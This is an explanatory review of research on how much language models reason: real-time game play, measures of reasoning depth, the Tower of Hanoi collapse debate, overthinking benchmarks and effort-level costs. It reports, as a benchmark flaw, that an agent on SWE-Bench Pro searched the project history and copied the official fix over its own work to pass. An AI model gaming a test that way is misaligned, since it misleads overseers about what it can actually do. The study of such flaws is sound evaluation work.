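Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The fast one, DeepSeek-V3 without a thinking mode, chose one move per step. The slow one, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a long trace and then a plan of several moves. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models. R1 planned continuously, and before each step ended, V3 chose a move using the latest position and whatever R1 had written so far.

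Each player played 32 times per setting. The scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the averages over the three games at medium difficulty:

| Tokens per step | Fast model | Slow model | Both (AgileThinker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow model was the best player when it had plenty of time and by far the worst when it had little. For example, in one game of Snake, the fast model went for the nearest apple, trapped itself and crashed three steps later. The slow model detected the trap, but the snake kept moving while it reasoned, so it was working from a position two steps old. In AgileThinker, the fast model used the warning in the slow model's unfinished reasoning and turned towards a safer apple.

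Even the fastest of these games is very slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 4,000 tokens lasts roughly three minutes and a step of 32,000 lasts 25. When Wen and colleagues timed the games in minutes instead of tokens, with a step every six minutes, AgileThinker again did best in all three. In Freeway it scored 0.88, compared with 0.24 for the fast model and 0.12 for the slow one.

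Most of AgileThinker's advantage came from the division of labour between its two models, rather than from the extra capacity of running both at once. When the two had to share a single model's capacity at 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

R1, the slow model, scored only 0.01 when its reasoning was cut off at 4,000 tokens, because it seldom had a move ready. Having R1 write a program to choose the moves worked well in Freeway, where a simple search through the possible moves is enough. At 8,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 for R1's ordinary plans. In Snake, the program searched only a few moves ahead and scored 0.18.

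Combining the two models doesn't always give the best score. In the easy versions of Freeway and Snake, the fast model alone scored slightly higher than the combination. With 32,000 tokens per step, the slow model alone scored 0.96 on Snake, compared with 0.83 for the combination. Wen and colleagues also repeated the hard versions with DeepSeek-V3.2, a hybrid model that served as both the fast and the slow model. At 4,000 tokens per step, the combination averaged 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 for direct mode alone.

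### Learning when to stop thinking and act

How long to think depends on what can happen in the meantime. Suppose a player would choose a good move with probability *p* if it acted now and *q* after thinking for *k* more steps, and that in each step of waiting it has a chance *h* of being hit. Thinking pays if

*q* × (1 − *h*)^*k* > *p*.

If *p* = 0.70, *q* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.10, two steps of thought give a 77 percent chance of success, compared with 70 percent for acting at once. Three steps lower the chance to 69 percent, even though the model is much more likely to choose well if it survives. In a safe spot, where *h* is zero, thinking longer does not reduce the chance of success.

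Neither a fixed budget nor a fixed division of time between a fast and a slow model can adjust to such differences. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) therefore used reinforcement learning to train a single model, Qwen3-4B, to make the choice itself. They trained it on two games, Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing a road. The pace was much faster than in the earlier experiment, with a step every 50 to 400 tokens, or half a second to four seconds at 100 tokens per second.

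Their method has three parts. The model practises in games that keep moving, so it loses if it thinks for too long. The software adds each new position to the reasoning trace as soon as it appears, so the model can change its mind before it moves. And the games start slowly and speed up during training. The first ones allow 1,600 tokens per step, and after every 40 training rounds the allowance shrinks by the factor

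*ρ* = (final allowance ÷ 1,600)^(40/640).

For a final allowance of 50 tokens, *ρ* is about 0.81. The allowance falls from 1,600 to 1,288, then to 1,037, and reaches 50 after 640 rounds.

On the Snake tasks used in training, a model with ordinary training earned 2 percent of the possible reward at 50 tokens per step. Practice in moving games raised that to 55 percent, the mid-trace updates raised it to 60 percent, and the gradual speeding-up raised it to 85 percent. The updates helped much more at 200 tokens per step, where they raised the reward from 56 to 94 percent.

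Schneider and colleagues also sorted the lost games by cause. A loss through delay is one in which, for example, a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. A loss through error follows from a bad move. They compared their method with ordinary training and with training under budget forcing, the method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, which here forced a move before every step. These are the results for a Frogger task that none of the models had practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back:

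| Training | Tokens per step | Lost through delay (%) | Lost through error (%) | Won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Budget forcing | 400 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 |
| Budget forcing | 50 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| Real-time | 400 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 94.6 |
| Real-time | 50 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

At 50 tokens per step, the model with ordinary training never made a bad move but lost every game because of delays. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that paused the game while it thought. Budget forcing removed the delays, but at the faster pace the model made mistakes in three out of four games. The model with real-time training lost some games to delays and some to mistakes, but it won far more often than the other two. At 400 tokens per step, it did not have this advantage, and budget forcing did slightly better.

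Some reasoning was useful even under heavy time pressure. Schneider and colleagues trained another copy of the model to choose moves without any reasoning, and at every pace it did no better than the model with real-time training. It also did worse on tasks outside its training.

In this comparison, AgileThinker earned 18 percent of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks, while real-time training earned 83 percent. But this version of AgileThinker used a model with 4 billion parameters and had at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of the shortest interval that Wen and colleagues had tried. With so little time, the planner could hardly finish any reasoning before the position changed.

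Real-time training may be hard to use outside simulations because the developer has to slow the environment down at first and then speed it up, which is easy in a game but impossible on a real road. Schneider and colleagues also measured time in tokens, which leaves out delays from queues or a slow network. These can take up half a second before the model writes anything.

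## How is reasoning depth measured?

To judge whether a model reasons for long enough, or for too long, researchers need a measure of how much reasoning a problem calls for. They use the word "depth" for four different quantities:

- **Dependent steps:** the least number of steps that have to happen one after another to solve the problem.
- **Human time:** how long a person needs.
- **Tokens:** how much the model writes before it answers.
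- **Internal computation:** how much work the network does, including its serial depth, whether or not any of it appears as text.

### Why the four measures disagree

The number of dependent steps in a problem depends on what counts as a step. To work out 17 × 24, one person may add four partial products, another may subtract 17 from 17 × 25, and a third may remember the answer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) argue in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* that this makes depth ill-defined for most ordinary problems. A solver can split a problem up in many ways, and a model may know some of the parts from training.

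The time a person needs to solve a problem can overstate or understate how many reasoning tokens a model will use. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. A person can answer that at once, but most of the thinking models tested averaged more than 1,300 reasoning tokens on such questions.

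Trace length also depends on things unrelated to difficulty. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, each one lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens. Questions with numerical answers also led to longer traces, even when they asked for simple facts. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates the shortest trace a model needs for each problem and finds that many problems with long traces need little or no written reasoning.

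Internal computation can be large even when there is no trace at all, as with InfiLoop, the looped Sudoku solver.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

One way to control reasoning depth is to use a puzzle that can be made larger without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose such puzzles for the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, partly because they distrusted mathematics tests. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data.

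They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
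- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move the largest of *n* disks, the player first has to move the other *n* − 1 onto the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them back on top. The number of moves is therefore

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero on large ones with or without it.

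As the puzzles grew, the thinking models at first wrote longer traces. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the traces became shorter, although the models were mostly far below their token limit. Even when given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had a fundamental limit.

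Shojaee and colleagues also found that the number of moves predicts difficulty poorly across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suspect this is because the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. They use size only to compare versions of the same puzzle.

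### How much of the collapse came from the test?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, identified two faults in the experiment. The first is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the test counted every such case as a failure by the model.

The second is the length of the answers in the Tower of Hanoi. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution for 15 disks takes

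32,767 × 10 = 327,670 tokens,

about five times the limit. Even 13 disks would need about 82,000. Most of this output is routine. The smallest disk makes every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and only one legal move is possible in between. A solver doesn't even need the earlier moves to know which disk comes next. For example, 1,000 can be halved three times before it becomes odd, so move 1,000 belongs to the fourth-smallest disk. The puzzle takes 32,767 moves, but the reasoning behind them is much shallower.

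Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. The same puzzle can therefore look deep or shallow depending on the form of the answer:

| Measure | Listing every move | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the solution | 32,767 | 32,767 |
| Time for a person | About 9 hours, at one move a second | Perhaps a few minutes for a programmer |
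| Tokens | About 328,000 | Under 5,000 |
| Maximum serial depth of a 60-layer model | About 20 million layer steps | Under 300,000 |

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without being able to carry out the steps. But they removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from their results.

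The corrections leave part of the collapse unexplained. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a full solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen points out that a model may cut a long answer short on purpose, and quotes one that did. But with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, which is different from stopping early.

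Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution to that case is long but easy, because one pair can ferry all the others across in 197 trips. The hardest cases, on which the model also used the most tokens, had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

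A sudden collapse can also come from a steady rate of small mistakes. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi is

*p* raised to the power (2ⁿ − 1).

If the model chose the right move 99 percent of the time, regardless of the number of disks, it would solve 73 percent of puzzles with five disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with nine.

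*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It keeps the puzzle at ten disks and varies how many of the opening moves the model must list. It also shuffles the disk labels so that the model can't use a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, as the paper's formula for accumulating errors predicts. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

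### What later models do

Newer models still fail on large puzzles when they have to do all the work in text. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50 percent. They take this as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because they would expect real step-by-step reasoning to get worse gradually. That conclusion doesn't follow, as the arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi shows.

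Koplow and colleagues designed a task that leaves less room for shortcuts. The model gets 32 rows of zeros and ones, each with a label determined by hidden rules. A rule "fires" when certain digits in a row are all 1, and the label is 1 if an odd number of rules fire. Some of the rules are already known. To find the next one, the model has to work out which known rules fire in each row, remove their effect on the label, and find which three of twelve digits explain what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

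GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both at high effort, gave this many correct answers:

| Known rules | Sol, text only | Opus, text only | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests at the largest size ended in server errors.

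The formulas are random, so a memorised solution is a less likely explanation here than in the Tower of Hanoi. Being able to run the code also mattered more than having it. Two small Qwen3 models lost the ability to run a program just after using it to solve one step. The program was still in their context, but fewer than 1 percent of their answers to the next step were right.

Koplow and colleagues use "depth" to mean the number of known rules. However, a model can check those rules in any order, so the number seems to measure the amount of work more than the length of a chain of reasoning.

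Like using code, dividing a task among a huge number of small model calls can keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this and made no mistakes in more than a million steps, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi needs with 20 disks.

### Scoring too much and too little thinking together

OptimalThinkingBench, from researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, combines an easy half and a hard half in one score. The easy half, which has short answers, penalises models that reason at length about everything, and the hard half penalises those that never reason. A test with only one half would miss one of these faults.

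The easy half has 133 simple mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions in 72 subjects. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions and their answers, then attempted each question eight times. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if all eight attempts matched the original answer. The same model also marked the answers in the test, so a mistake it made every time would count as correct.

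For the hard half, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for tasks where thinking matters more than model size. They kept a task only if Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode beat the much larger Qwen3-235B in direct mode by more than 10 percentage points. This left 60 competition mathematics problems and 50 questions for each of 11 kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a maze. Selecting tasks this way made thinking models likely to do well on this half.

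On the easy half, the score falls as the reasoning gets longer. Aggarwal and colleagues calculate accuracy under every limit from 0 to 1,000 reasoning tokens and take the average. For each correct answer, that works out as

credit = 1 − (reasoning tokens ÷ 1,000),

with a minimum of zero. Wrong answers earn nothing. The hard half counts only accuracy. The combined score is

*F*₁ = 2*EH* / (*E* + *H*),

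where *E* is the easy score and *H* the hard one.

Suppose a model answers four easy questions. It gets one right without reasoning (1 point), one right after 200 tokens of reasoning (0.8), one right after 1,500 tokens (0) and one wrong (0). Its accuracy is 75 percent, but *E* is 45. If *H* is 60, the combined score, *F*₁, is 51.4. A model that never reasons before answering might have an *E* of 95 and an *H* of 15. The ordinary average would be 55, but *F*₁ is 25.9 because it stays close to the lower score.

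Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, including these:

| Model and mode | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Easy score | Hard score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
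| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

The two Qwen3 rows show how much the ranking depends on the 1,000-token limit. Thinking almost tripled the model's accuracy on hard problems and slightly raised it on easy ones, from 96.9 to 98.3 percent. Yet the combined score fell because the model wrote about 1,600 tokens per easy question, which takes 16 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Many users would accept that wait for a model that solves hard problems, so the ranking reflects a particular choice about how heavily to penalize token use.

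The easy half also counts only tokens in the separate reasoning trace, so a model is not penalized for any working it puts into a direct answer.

Aggarwal and colleagues then tried to improve the scores. A router that chose a mode for each question raised the Qwen3 models' average from 24.3 to 46.9. A perfect router, using direct mode for every easy question and thinking mode for every hard one, would have reached 61.2. That is still below the score of o3, which solved more of the hard problems. Of five training methods for shortening reasoning, only AdaptThink did not reduce accuracy on the hard questions. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's combined score from 24.5 to 38.3.

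In 2026, HRBench compared ways of switching modes on both accuracy and token use. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) covers only overthinking, but measures it within each trace. Across six models, the average share of redundant tokens ranged from 41.1 to 74.4 percent. The share was highest on MATH500, at 78.8 percent, but the difference in accuracy there was only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a smaller share of tokens was redundant (61.4 percent), but the difference in accuracy was 16.98 points. The share of redundant tokens is therefore a poor guide to the difference in accuracy.

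### Accuracy per token

A simpler measure divides accuracy by the number of tokens, but it can favour a model that gives short, mostly wrong answers. On the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench, GPT-4o solved 9.8 percent of the problems using 694 tokens per problem, while o3 solved 65 percent using 6,273. GPT-4o scores higher on this measure, with 0.14 correct answers per 1,000 tokens compared with 0.10 for o3, even though it solved less than a sixth as many problems.

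A fairer comparison gives thinking and non-thinking models the same number of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues did this by letting the non-thinking models make more attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The non-thinking models came close to the thinking models on MATH-500 but fell behind on AIME problems. This method still overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because in ordinary use someone has to pick out the right answer.

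Researchers can also run one model with several reasoning budgets and compare the results. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which gains shrank as the budget grew, and accuracy sometimes fell.

### Why saturated tests hide the value of effort

More reasoning can't raise a score that is already perfect. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks. One was to build the core of a business accounting system, and the other was to build software for two-dimensional technical drawing. The model got full marks at every level on both tasks, 5 out of 5 and 31 out of 31, but the cost and time varied widely:

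| Effort level | Accounting: cost | Accounting: minutes | Drawing: cost | Drawing: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.00 | 3.4 | $6.95 | 23.8 |
| Medium | $1.85 | 6.9 | $8.09 | 37.4 |
| High | $2.71 | 11.2 | $7.09 | 31.9 |
| Extra-high | $4.37 | 17.8 | $13.36 | 52.0 |
| Max | $4.79 | 24.4 | $15.93 | 76.5 |

Low effort is clearly the best choice for someone who needs only these two programs. But the results don't show whether max effort would help with a harder program, and Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter.

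The researchers chose the drawing task because it seemed to leave room for improvement. At first, the model scored 29 out of 31 at every level, with the same two failures each time. This made them suspicious, and they found that faults in their checking program had caused both failures.

Whether a test is saturated depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2 out of 5 on the accounting task and 0 out of 31 on the drawing task, so extra effort could have made a visible difference for that model. A test can also be too hard to show a benefit from extra effort. In the Tower of Hanoi, thinking mode showed a benefit over direct mode only with an intermediate number of disks, since both modes did equally well with very few disks and equally badly with very many.

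## Does more thinking give better answers?

Results from early reasoning models suggested that more thinking gives better answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate as its reasoning traces grew longer, but training was also improving its mathematics, so longer traces may explain only part of the gain. Muennighoff and colleagues' budget forcing better isolated the effect of longer reasoning, because it raised the score of a model that had already finished training.

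Effort levels allow a fairer test, because the same model answers the same questions at every level. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each problem. GPT-5.6 Terra got 7.3 percent right with reasoning off, 89.7 percent at low effort and 97.0 percent at extra-high. Most of its gain came from turning reasoning on, and much less from reasoning longer. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, scoring 79.7 percent with reasoning off and 72.3 percent at low effort, perhaps because with reasoning off it puts its working in the answer.

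### What effort adds on long jobs

Effort also pays off in work that takes many steps. In *Argo-Bench*, an agent searches the records of a simulated food delivery company, spread over 235 tables, and then acts on what it finds, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or forecasting costs. The grader scores most of these actions by their consequences in the simulation. These are the average scores, where 100 is a perfect result:

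| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

Each model did each task only once per effort level, so a difference of two or three points means little by itself. But the benchmark ran seven GPT-6 and Claude models at all four levels, and all 21 increases in effort raised the score, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. The last three models in the table gained from low to medium and then stopped improving.

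Extra effort can help, as it did on a task where the agent has to report whether discount offers paid off, separately for members and non-members. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays on record for weeks. An agent that relies on contract dates therefore counts some people as members after their membership has ended. Of 47 combinations of model and effort level, only three produced the right table: Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at extra-high. All three models failed at every lower level.

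GPT-6.1 Sol also started with the contract dates. It then checked them against one day's orders and found 1,057 orders that its rule assigned to members but that had no member benefit. It rebuilt the rule twice before the numbers matched. At high effort, Opus ran a weaker check. It correctly found that 99.9 percent of orders with a benefit fell within its membership periods, but this check couldn't reveal people it had wrongly counted as members.

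### Underthinking, overthinking and inverse scaling

Stopping at the weaker check is an example of underthinking, and *Argo-Bench* describes a more serious one. In a task about refund fraud, Opus at high effort found 98 storefronts with suspicious refunds, froze payments to all of them and scored 9.4. At extra-high, it found the same 98 but kept investigating. It worked out that 72 were honest kitchens with loyal customers who had each complained a couple of times, left those alone and scored 88.9. More effort didn't always help, though. Astra froze no innocent storefronts at low and high effort, but it did at medium and extra-high.

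*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) documented the opposite fault, overthinking, on easy problems, where a long trace wastes tokens even if the answer is right. A stronger claim is that longer reasoning can make answers worse, which researchers call inverse scaling.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning traces grew. There was little decline even on older problems known to cause more trouble for larger models than for smaller ones. The researchers therefore built five main tasks intended to produce a decline, and added 15 related to safety. They counted a fall in accuracy only if it exceeded 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The results show that longer reasoning can do harm under some conditions, but not how common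 this is in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen to cause it.

Newer models still show little harm from longer thinking on standard tests. In Sun and colleagues' results for the 2026 AIME, seven of the eight models did best at their highest effort level, one of them in a tie. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3 percent at high effort to 95.3 percent at max, well within the margin of error.

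Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that when a model that answers questions about sound reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell sharply. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the results erratic. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak slightly, to 77.1 percent, with reasoning of only 35 to 40 tokens.

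### What a higher level gains and loses

A model's average score can rise with more effort even if it fails some questions that it got right with less. To look for such losses, Sun and colleagues compared effort levels task by task. Besides the AIME, they used GPQA's science questions, with four attempts at each, and two tests for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. They also used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve repairing real software projects. Because of the cost, each agent attempted each task only once per effort level.

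The table gives the percentage correct at low effort and at the highest level tested, for the six models that have a low setting and complete results. The SWE-Bench Pro scores are from a corrected version of the test.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
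| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |

Most of the scores rose. The two declines amount to three tasks for Sonnet 5 and four for Kimi K3.

With more effort, models could solve new tasks but fail others they had solved before. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it gained 21 questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16. It failed those five on all four attempts at medium effort. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five when it went from high to extra-high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

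Sun and colleagues call these losses "regressions", but point out that they can arise without any real decline. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task, then the chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on the next is

*p*(1 − *p*).

If a model solves a task half the time, it has a one in four chance of passing on the first run and failing on the second, and the same chance of the reverse. With 26 such tasks, it would lose and gain about 6.5 each just by trying again at the same effort level. Sol had eight losses and five gains. If each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least that uneven would happen 58 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that extra-high effort hurt Sol.

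Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and extra-high effort. They conclude that such losses occur at rates comparable to chance. That matters little to a user whose only run fails, but it means lower effort wouldn't reliably have succeeded either.

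### When the answer is already in the files

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from copying. The original test left each project's full history on the agent's computer, including the later change that fixed the bug. Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at extra-high.

In one case, Sol solved the task with reasoning off in 15 calls to the model, for $0.19. With reasoning set to extra-high, it made the same repair, then searched the history, found the official fix and overwrote its own work with it. That took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs counted as successes on the test.

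Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access. At low effort, Sol's score hardly changed (61.4 percent before and 59.1 after), but at extra-high it fell from 77.3 to 59.1, the same as its low-effort score. At their highest effort level, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected test. But Terra, Luna, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still did better at their highest level than at low, so copying doesn't explain every gain.

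### Paying for effort that a task doesn't need

To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. Extra effort can't raise the success rate on these tasks, so any added cost is wasted. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, a 4.54-fold increase. On Terminal-Bench, it rose 2.51-fold. The largest increase for any model and test was 42-fold.

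Longer reasoning was only part of the extra cost. Sol's calls per task on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and an agent sends the whole history of the job with every call. If each step adds about the same amount of text, *n* calls require the model to read

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

steps' worth of text, so doubling the calls almost quadruples the reading. The charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, about 3.5-fold, which is close to what this formula predicts.

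For the same reason, turning reasoning off can raise the total cost. On tasks that it solved at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The job cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off, even though there were no reasoning tokens to pay for.

Sun and colleagues included the user's waiting time in the cost, valuing it at $33.54 an hour, the average wage in the United States. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, this raised the cost at extra-high effort from $1.24 to $4.62, which corresponds to about six minutes of waiting. The higher figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting.

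Customers can't easily detect the waste, because a successful run doesn't show whether a cheaper one would have succeeded too. Economists call such a purchase a credence good. Car repair is an example, since many drivers can't judge even afterwards whether they needed the work.

### Starting low and trying again

Sun and colleagues also evaluated "naïve laddering", a simple form of escalation that goes straight from the lowest effort level to the highest after a failed check. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0 percent at fixed extra-high effort to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17.4 percent. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent, while its cost fell by 30.5 percent. All eight models solved more tasks with laddering, but four cost more, which can happen under the escalation cost rule when many first attempts fail.

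The comparison favours laddering, because it gets two attempts and the fixed level gets one. Sun and colleagues calculated laddering's score by combining runs they already had, and counted a task as solved if a run at either level solved it. Laddering therefore can never solve fewer tasks than the top level alone.

A fairer test on DeepSWE gave every strategy a second attempt after a failure. This table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the average cost per task:

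| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Two attempts at the top effort level solved the most tasks, so laddering saved money but was somewhat less accurate. Laddering did much better than two attempts at low effort, so its advantage came from the higher effort level as well as the second attempt.

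Like the language-model version of SOFAI, laddering depends on a checker, which few everyday requests have. Without one, the model would have to choose its level from the task description. In Sun and colleagues' tests, choosing levels this way was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

### Why comparing models misleads

Some evidence suggests that agents do worse when they think more. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports. For example, one agent might claim that a new version of some software works while a monitoring screen shows it failing. The model has to find the truth, repair the damage and hand over the job properly, usually within 20 steps. Across ten models at high effort, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.70, where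 −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

But these models differ in much more than how long they reason. A weak model may write a long trace because it is struggling, much as the slowest student in an exam may be the one who knows least. Making that student hurry wouldn't raise the mark. To learn what reasoning does, one has to change the effort level and keep the model the same:

| Model | Reasoning tokens per task, low → high | Tasks passed (%), low → high | Ran out of steps (%), low → high |
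|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 → 553 | 23.5 → 25.2 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
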